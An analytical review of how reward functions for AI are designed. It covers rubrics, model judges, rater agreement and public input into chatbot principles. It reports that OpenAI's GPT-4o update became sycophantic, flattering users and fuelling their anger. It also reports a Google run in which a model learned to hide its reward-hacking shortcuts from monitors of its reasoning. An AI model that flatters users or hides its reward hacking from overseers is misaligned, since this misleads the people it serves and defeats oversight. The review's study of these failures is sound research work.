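People notice an omission more easily once they can see its effects. Ma and colleagues had someone watch a simulated humanoid run and type comments about its gait, which GPT-4 used to revise the reward. The new runner was slightly slower, but a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it to the runner Eureka had produced from the task metric alone. Text2Reward, another system from 2023, lets non-experts correct a robot the same way, according to *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*.

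Ma and colleagues also found that Eureka did better when it started from a human reward function, even a poor one. They suspect that people know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them. That may be true of the researchers who build benchmarks, but the students in Bond and colleagues' study missed about half of the objectives they cared about, so lay people may also need help identifying which quantities matter.

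None of the tests that varied instruction quality used instructions from lay people. Kwon and colleagues came closest when they reworded the user's part of the prompt for a "stubborn" negotiator. They replaced the keyword with synonyms, swapped the example negotiations and changed the explanations. The quality of the explanations mattered most, which suggests it would help to ask people why they want something as well as what they want.

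Someone also has to check the evidence that the judging model relies on. While preparing *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the researchers watched videos that a model had been scoring and found that the camera angle hid the outcome in some of them. They also discovered that some of the task descriptions were wrong.

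## Reports from deployed language models

A company that sells a chatbot has to score answers to almost any question, a much broader task than writing rewards for a simulated robot. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave.

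Different people supply these signals. Company staff write the principles, sometimes after consulting the public. Engineers write automatic tests. For example, in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair software. The reward was the fraction of failing tests that the repair fixed, or zero if it broke a test that had passed before. Domain experts write rubrics, hired raters compare answers, users click thumbs up or down, and other language models do a growing share of the grading. Engineers then weight and combine the signals. OpenAI calls the choice of signals a difficult question and does not give the weights it used.

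Companies choose what to publish, so their reports can show that a failure happened but not how common such failures are. A company has more reason to explain a failure that its users noticed than one that nobody saw. A company's admission of a bad decision is more credible than a claim of success, but outsiders usually can't repeat the training to check the explanation. The reports that accompany new models focus on testing. For instance, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers safety tests and reward hacking, and includes a detailed alignment assessment.

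### How far hired raters agree

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between short clips of their behavior. OpenAI applied this method to language in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Companies still use such data. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists human preference data among the material used in later training stages.

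The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, when coin tosses would have given 50%. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer and that contractors make mistakes independently, each being right with probability a. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73

which gives a ≈ 0.84. On these assumptions, about one judgement in six was a mistake. Some of the disagreement was probably a difference in taste, however, and in those cases a reward model has no single right answer to learn.

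Li and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on rankings from non-experts can't recognise expert quality because it inherits the raters' limits. This is too strong as a general rule, because people can recognise better work than they can produce, as the bowling trainers did. The argument is more convincing where judging takes expertise. For example, a non-expert may not know which details the introduction to a technical paper should leave out.

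### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

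The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In a hypothetical example, the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Two new signals, each with a weight of 0.3, both score the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

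| Signals in use | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Primary and one new signal | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Primary and both new signals | 1.10 | 1.14 |

An engineer who tested either new signal separately would find that the candid answer scores higher. The flattering answer scores higher only when the two signals are combined, even though nobody reduced the weight on the primary signal.

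OpenAI's first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, explained more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user clicks thumbs up or down moments after reading an answer, but the harm from bad advice about a job or a marriage may take months to appear.

Before OpenAI released the update, the results of its standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Expert testers, who are experienced model designers familiar with the Model Spec, also talked to it. They did not name sycophancy as a problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite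 the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers' unease was the best warning OpenAI had, but the case is limited evidence for expert judgement because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel that something is off about an update that turns out to be fine. If they feel this about most updates, the warning carried little information. Even so, OpenAI now says it will treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

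*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary, criticizes OpenAI for never promising to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. Its author would use them only to assess models. The commentary quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI would presumably reply that the ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

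OpenAI might still have released the update if it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only to assess the model, not to train it. Its trials with users already measure these ratings, along with which answers users choose and how much they use the product, and the update did well in its trial. OpenAI therefore used much the same kind of evidence in both training the model and approving it. Eureka's task metric had a similar double role.

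Sycophancy has persisted since then. Willison, in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, quotes a 2026 study in which Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for it in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Graders rarely have a correct answer to check against on these two subjects.

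### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out whether a model is cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also accidentally penalized this written reasoning. These shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended.

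Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any model Google released. During training, words related to hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

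If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that number rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features did, it would end up taking 126.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled during the run, while the number it did mention fell by only about a tenth. Someone who monitored the run by searching for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, presumably because the model had begun to mention its shortcuts more briefly or in other words.

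In a comparable Google run, the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate throughout training. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although it rests on two runs. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Google's run is a small, real example of the weakness Byrnes conceded in reward functions that read a system's thoughts. It differs from most of specialists' errors in designing rewards because nobody chose this reward function. The designers meant to penalise shortcuts, but a mistake in the training setup produced a different reward function.

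### A checklist turned into a number

Automatic tests work for software and mathematics, where a program can check the result. Much of what people ask a chatbot has no such check, and companies increasingly use rubrics for it. *Rubric-based Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual formula:

reward = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ

Each w is the weight of one criterion. In the simplest version, each g is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A language model usually decides which.

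Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a sudden, very severe headache. Answer A is clear and thorough but suggests waiting until the morning. Answer B only tells the person to call an ambulance.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent medical care | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lists other warning signs | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Avoids a firm diagnosis | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 1 | 1 |
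| Total | 11 | 6 | 8 |

Answer A scores 6 out of 11, or 0.55, and B scores 0.73. B correctly ranks higher, but A earns more than half the points even though its advice could kill someone. The result also depends on how finely the author divides each topic. If the author replaces "uses plain language" with four criteria worth 1 point each (short sentences, no jargon, a clear layout and a friendly tone), A earns all four points and B perhaps two. Both answers then score 9 out of 14. Weber and colleagues found the same effect in the weights people give to objectives.

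*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) notes that a single right-or-wrong check is a special case of the formula, with one criterion and a weight of 1. The method gives each question its own rubric. According to Paper Notes' *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model reads the question and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 weighted criteria. The model being trained then writes 16 answers, and a judge model scores each one.

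The judge can mark each criterion separately, leaving a program to apply the formula, or it can read the whole rubric and give one overall score. The second method did best. Scale AI's summary, also called *Rubrics as Rewards*, reports that it scored 0.3194 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with marking criteria written by physicians, compared with 0.2489 for a judge that simply rated each answer on a scale. Rubrics written by a model therefore helped another model meet standards set by physicians. But a judge that gives one overall score doesn't have to follow the rubric's weights when deciding how much each criterion counts.

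Rubrics also seem to make a reward harder to exploit. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Chasing the Tail* that rubrics substantially reduced over-optimisation, in which a model's reward keeps rising while its answers stop improving. The researchers stress comparing very good answers that differ from one another to write criteria that separate excellent answers from merely good ones. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining rubrics for open questions with automatic checks for questions with checkable answers beat either signal alone.

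### What experts add to a checklist

Gunjal and colleagues' method uses expertise indirectly, through the reference answers. Experts can also guide the criteria directly, as in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026). Those experts may still leave things out, as the surgeons did when they taught.

Results from *Into the Unknown* (2026) are more encouraging. Scientists each read and criticised three AI-written follow-ups to one of their own papers, without knowing which model had written which. Rubrics fixed before the scientists saw any of these follow-ups covered an average of 89% to 100% of their criticisms, depending on the question the scientists were answering.

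Broad criteria make high coverage easier to reach. "The evidence supports the conclusions" covers many specific complaints, but a judge applying it still has to find the fault in the paper. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the weights are right. Still, checking a list against the scientists' criticisms is a more demanding test than asking experts whether it looks complete.

How much detail an expert gives may also matter. Li and colleagues had an AI agent build tests for other AI agents, including the marking criteria and model solutions, and varied how much direction AI researchers gave it. They then scored Claude Opus 5 on the finished tests, taking a lower score to mean a harder test. Separate checks were meant to exclude tests that were hard only because they were broken.

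| Direction from researchers | Test on replies to peer reviewers | Test on avoiding dead-end research ideas |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence stating the aim | 83.1 | 90.7 |
| Detailed specification and a list of sources | 65.9 | 84.4 |

With no direction, the agent chose its own subject and produced a test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98. The detailed specification made a large difference on one test and a modest one on the other. Each test had only ten tasks. The detailed specification also supplied sources as well as instructions, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

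None of these projects had lay people write the criteria. Patients could say that an answer should be clear and kind, and they are the best judges of both. But writing the criterion worth the most in the headache example takes medical knowledge that many patients don't have.

### When the judge prefers a machine's writing

A good rubric still needs a judge that applies it properly. On average, strong models agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities. The correlation between scores was 0.57 among the experts, 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra and the experts, and 0.43 between a weaker model and the experts. Soundness was the hardest quality for everyone to judge, and the only one on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity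 in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), model judges made the same choice as human annotators in 46 of 60 comparisons of likely impact and 43 of 60 comparisons of originality.

AI systems had produced all the ideas in the *InsightPro* sample, so a judge biased towards machine writing could still have scored well. Other studies have found that bias. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people first. A Qwen model judging the overall usefulness of the same kind of reviews gave the human ones a score of 310 on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. Taken literally, that gap means a human review would beat a GPT-5.2 review in about one comparison in 280,000.

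Li and colleagues studied the bias in academic papers. They removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. They then had a model judge which version was better, showing the two in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge. The judges chose the model-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. When GPT-5.6 designed the rubrics, the model-written section scored higher every time.

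The rubrics explain part of this result. They listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so introductions gained marks for summarising the entire paper and human authors lost marks for what they had deliberately left out. Coverage can help make an introduction good, but the rubrics scored it as if it were the goal. A model trained on such a reward would learn to write more of what the judge already overrates.

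Meta's remedy, first published in September 2026, uses experts' finished work, which avoids the gaps that appear when experts try to explain what they know. A program revises the instructions for writing rubrics until sections written by experts outscore those written by a machine. In an early trial with 13 papers, the human sections went from 4.2 points behind to as much as 2.76 ahead on papers the program hadn't used for the revisions. But the method assumes that the human section is better, and the resulting criteria could reward signs of human authorship instead of good writing.

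Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing human papers of different quality with GPT-5.6's writing. The human papers scored higher by 1.39 points when they were high quality, 0.95 when medium and 0.37 when low, so the rubrics do respond to quality. But since even the low-quality human papers scored higher, either they were better than GPT-5.6's writing or the rubrics partly reward a human style.

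They then trained a mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the new rubrics. After one round, it scored 11.0 on those rubrics, on a scale where human writing scores 10, but its score on a second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Another round that included the second set reversed the drop. Its final score on the harshest of three sets was 9.6, up from 8.1.

There is much less evidence from human judges. In blind comparisons based on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. They preferred its stories by 19 to 1. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) notes that these 38 judgements are the evidence behind one researcher's claim to have "solved" the problem of poor AI writing, and that nobody outside Meta had tested the method. Margins this wide are unlikely to be due to chance, but the judges had designed the training and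 knew which faults it was meant to remove. They also never compared the trained model's writing with the human originals.

The method also did worse on Wikipedia articles, where the trained model reached only 4.0 on the same scale. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to a judge that was too weak. On stories, the model scored 8.2, but its sentences grew to an average of 27 words, compared with 17 for the human authors, and the judge's scores did not reflect this. Adding a small program that measured sentence length and other surface features brought the average down to 20 words without changing the rubric score.

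## Projects that let affected people set the objective

Better rubrics and judges can help a reward function match its author's intent, but someone else may have had a better right to decide what it should reward. The people a system affects, domain experts and developers each have a reasonable claim to that decision.

### Three claims to the decision

Affected people live with the results and know their own priorities best. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) add in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the people a system harms most are well placed to recognise the harm.

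In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) describe a problem with relying on the public's judgement. Alice, a member of the public, compares a chatbot's replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, but she has no medical training and may choose the more dangerous reply. Her choice depends on both what she wants and her prediction of which reply will achieve it, and the prediction can be wrong. A defender of Alice's claim to set the objective can answer that she should have been asked what the reply should achieve, because her lack of training matters much less for that question. Lay people also make mistakes when they write rewards, but they can be given help with the writing and still keep the decision.

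The case for domain experts is that they foresee harm, as when a psychiatrist knows that a kind of reassurance tends to backfire with suicidal patients. But two psychiatrists who agree on the risk can still disagree about when to override a patient's wish for privacy, because knowing what a reply will cause doesn't settle how much each consequence matters. The patient's opinion on that surely counts too. An expert might respond that a patient in crisis can want something they would later regret, so someone has to set the rule in advance.

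Unlike a thousand survey respondents, developers can test a reward function, withdraw it if it fails, and answer to courts and regulators for the damage. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a published standard gives outsiders something to examine and criticise. But outsiders can't overrule it, and a company has its own interests, such as getting a thumbs-up from users. The best answer to these objections is probably that a regulator can hold a company to a written standard more easily than to an unwritten one.

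Even an organisation that wants to consult affected people can leave them out. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using a program that scores a family's risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), the county said it had consulted "key external stakeholders", who were its own staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. No official document includes what affected families told researchers in a 2019 study, even as something the county considered and rejected.

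### Teaching a system one person's values

One way to give affected people control is to build a separate reward model for each of them. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, tried this at their university. Twenty-one people taught a program what "respectful" meant on a small grid of four separately owned orchards. Another nine decided whether a self-driving car should swerve in accidents where someone would be hurt either way.

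Participants watched a few varied examples and explained in a sentence or two whether the behaviour was right. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to guess what participants were basing their judgements on and to suggest other things they might consider, such as whether the agent picked up litter. They then used it to ask about the case where its uncertainty was highest. This produced a reward model that scores a whole trajectory 1 or 0. Each participant also labelled 50 cases, and the researchers used some of these to test the reward model.

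| Method | Respect: balanced accuracy | Car dilemmas: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with suggestions | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| A neural network for each person, 30 labels each | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everyone, same labels pooled | 48% | 77% |

For respect, the pooled network did no better than guessing, even with 630 labels. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair used the same set. More labels wouldn't help much, because participants really did disagree. In the car dilemmas, where people agreed more, pooling barely hurt performance. The conversation did worse there than either network, though it used only six examples from each person.

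Several participants said that their idea of respect had changed during the conversation, often because of the program's suggestions. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit, since it helped people work out what they thought. It also gives whoever writes the suggestions some influence over the values the system then learns.

Blair and colleagues didn't train an agent on these reward models. They expect an agent's accuracy to follow the reward model's, citing Kwon and colleagues' work with GPT-3. But in Kwon and colleagues' two-player games, the learner was far more accurate than the reward model that judged it.

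Stating a reward in plain language can also let the people who run a service set its objective. Behari and colleagues (2024) worked with ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit whose health workers phone pregnant women and new mothers. In simulation, they used a language model to turn priorities of the kind a health worker might state into reward functions for the program that decides whom to call. If the number of calls is fixed, prioritizing one group of mothers means fewer calls for another, so the mothers also have a claim to a say in the priorities.

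### Combining people who disagree

A food charity can't follow a separate reward function for each person, because it has to make a single decision about where each donation goes. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues had a charity's donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff build the rule that decides where food goes. Each person built a model of their own views, which was used to vote on their behalf. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains that each model ranks the options and the *Borda rule* combines the rankings, giving an option more points the higher each model ranks it.

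Lee and colleagues reported that people saw the process as fairer and that it improved the distribution of food. *The Right to AI* (2025) concludes from this and a similar project that people are more likely to trust a system when they understand how and why it uses data. It also warns that people tire of being consulted if nothing changes.

Averaging everyone's weights would be simpler than voting. Suppose a donor cares only about quick collection, a volunteer only about short drives, and a recipient only about sending food where need is greatest. They score four invented plans out of 10:

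| Plan | Donor | Volunteer | Recipient | Score with averaged weights | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest pantry, at once | 10 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Wait until a volunteer is passing | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Neediest pantry, at once | 8 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Some of each | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

With averaged weights, each concern counts for a third and the mixed plan wins. Yet all three people rank it third out of four, and it would lose a vote against any other plan by two to one. Now suppose that each person needs a score of at least 8, because below that the donor stops giving, the volunteer quits and the recipient's shelves are empty. The mixed plan is then the only one that all three reject.

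The Borda rule ranks the mixed plan last and ties the other three, each of which gives somebody nothing. Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. If 7 is good enough for everyone, the mixed plan is arguably the fairest of the four, even though it ranks last. Neither method is right in both cases, and whoever picks the method makes part of the decision.

If the scores capture everything people want, averaging never picks a plan that all of them like less than some other plan. The mixed plan fails because a weighted sum can't represent a minimum that each person insists on. Averaging also encourages people to exaggerate, since a donor who multiplies every weight by ten will outvote the other two unless someone puts the weights on a common scale.

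### Public principles for chatbots

The largest projects have mostly asked the public for written principles. Huang and colleagues, at the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, recruited 1,002 US adults. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but included only people who had heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on each other's. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

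Moderators cut the statements to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that training on principles couldn't meet, such as having the AI report crimes. The researchers then ranked the rest by *group-aware consensus*. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, and each statement's score was

share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

They took statements, starting with the highest-scoring, until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in the list of principles, or *constitution*, that Anthropic already used. In effect, a statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. Finally, they reworded each one as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

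About half the concepts in the public's list were also in Anthropic's. The public's principles emphasised objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. Raters found no significant difference in helpfulness, but they slightly favoured the model trained on Anthropic's list for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, or about 53% of comparisons.

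The public's most widely supported ideas all went into an experimental model and changed it slightly. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed the principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which weights do in a reward function.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly addresses this by multiplying the levels of support in the two groups. The larger group had roughly two-thirds of the voters. If 95% of them and 50% of the smaller group support a statement, about 79% of all voters support it, but it scores only 0.475 and fails. But the formula protects only groups that the software finds. Suppose 5% of each group are blind, and all of them reject a principle about illustrating answers with pictures, while everyone else supports it. The principle still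 passes easily, with a score of 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90.

### How much OpenAI adopted

OpenAI used public input to revise its existing Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible answers to each request and explaining their rankings. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Model Spec reflects people's views, because GPT-5 had already been trained on data about human preferences and could have relied on them where the wording was vague.

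Researchers and a model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred some and rejected others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, gives an example of each. One adopted change clarified that the model may write political content about any politician or party for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of mass manipulation. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred until it had better safeguards.

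The rejection illustrates the developer's claim. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a tailored message that looks harmless in one conversation could be dangerous in ten million. But it also shows that the company made the decisions, with the public as advisers. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it lists legitimacy as one of the project's limitations.

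In a follow-up, the public did supply numbers. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, used criteria that the participants had rated from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). People could also add criteria of their own, which only they rated. After cleaning, the data covered 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. In the full version, an answer that meets a criterion earns

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

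The total is then divided by the highest achievable score. Before that division, a criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average is worth 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that one person invents and rates at 10. If eight people rate a criterion at 10 and eight others rate it at −10, it is worth nothing, even though all 16 feel strongly about it. A criterion that all 16 rate at 1 is worth 2.

A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views. With either version, a person shown two new answers preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare models and don't report training a model on them.

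### Public aims and expert rules

Konya and colleagues let the public choose the aims for how a chatbot should answer questions about mental health, and had experts work out how to meet them. About 300 Americans discussed what the answers should achieve, GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements that drew support across different groups, and seven mental health experts improved the drafts. About 300 other people then voted on the objectives. The project kept those with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in the least supportive group.

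The experts then wrote 9 to 27 rules for each of three kinds of question, and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A language model scores from −1 to 1 how well an answer follows each rule, and the reward is a weighted average of those scores. A rule's weight for one objective is the share of experts who think it helps minus the share who think it hurts. Its final weight is the average across all objectives.

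Public support for each set of objectives was between 96% and 98%, compared with 76% for a policy on mental health from an earlier project. On 65 test answers, the reward correlated closely with experts' judgements of how well the answers met the objectives (r = 0.84). The researchers tested the reward as a measure and didn't train a model with it.

Konya and colleagues suspect that support was so high because people who disagree about what works can still agree about what they want. I think that's partly right, but people can also agree on a list of aims without agreeing on how much of one to give up for another. The public ranked the objectives by preference, but the formula doesn't use that ranking. Suppose there are only two objectives, keeping users safe and making them feel respected, and every expert thinks one rule will achieve only the first and another rule only the second. Both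 rules get a weight of 0.5, even if the public cares far more about safety. The division of labour was meant to leave the values to the public, but the formula weights the objectives equally by default.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that combining preferences is the wrong aim. They point out that values are hard to put on one scale, and that preferences change, depend on the situation, and come from reasons that a ranking doesn't record. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one thing against another. For anything broader, they want a system to follow standards that suit its role, such as the role of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake has negotiated and agreed on.

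A passenger who is late for a flight may want the driver to run a red light, and still agree that taxi drivers shouldn't. A program that learned from what passengers want during such rides would learn to run red lights. If someone instead asked those passengers, along with cyclists and pedestrians, how a taxi driver ought to behave, they would probably agree on much of the answer.

A norm still has to be turned into something a learner can train on. "Give cyclists enough room" doesn't specify how much room, or how long the car may wait behind a cyclist before overtaking. People also disagree about norms, and if everyone must agree, anyone who benefits from the current rules can block a change. A supporter of role-based norms could accept both points and reply that norms can still usefully set limits, which a designer can impose as constraints instead of weights, and leave the rest to some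 other procedure.

At the food charity, the donor and the volunteer might agree that any acceptable plan must score at least 8 for the recipient, because the charity's role is to feed people in need. That rules out the nearest pantry and the mixed plan that averaging chose. The remaining plans are one that gives the donor nothing and one that gives the volunteer nothing, and the charity's role doesn't settle which of them should get nothing.
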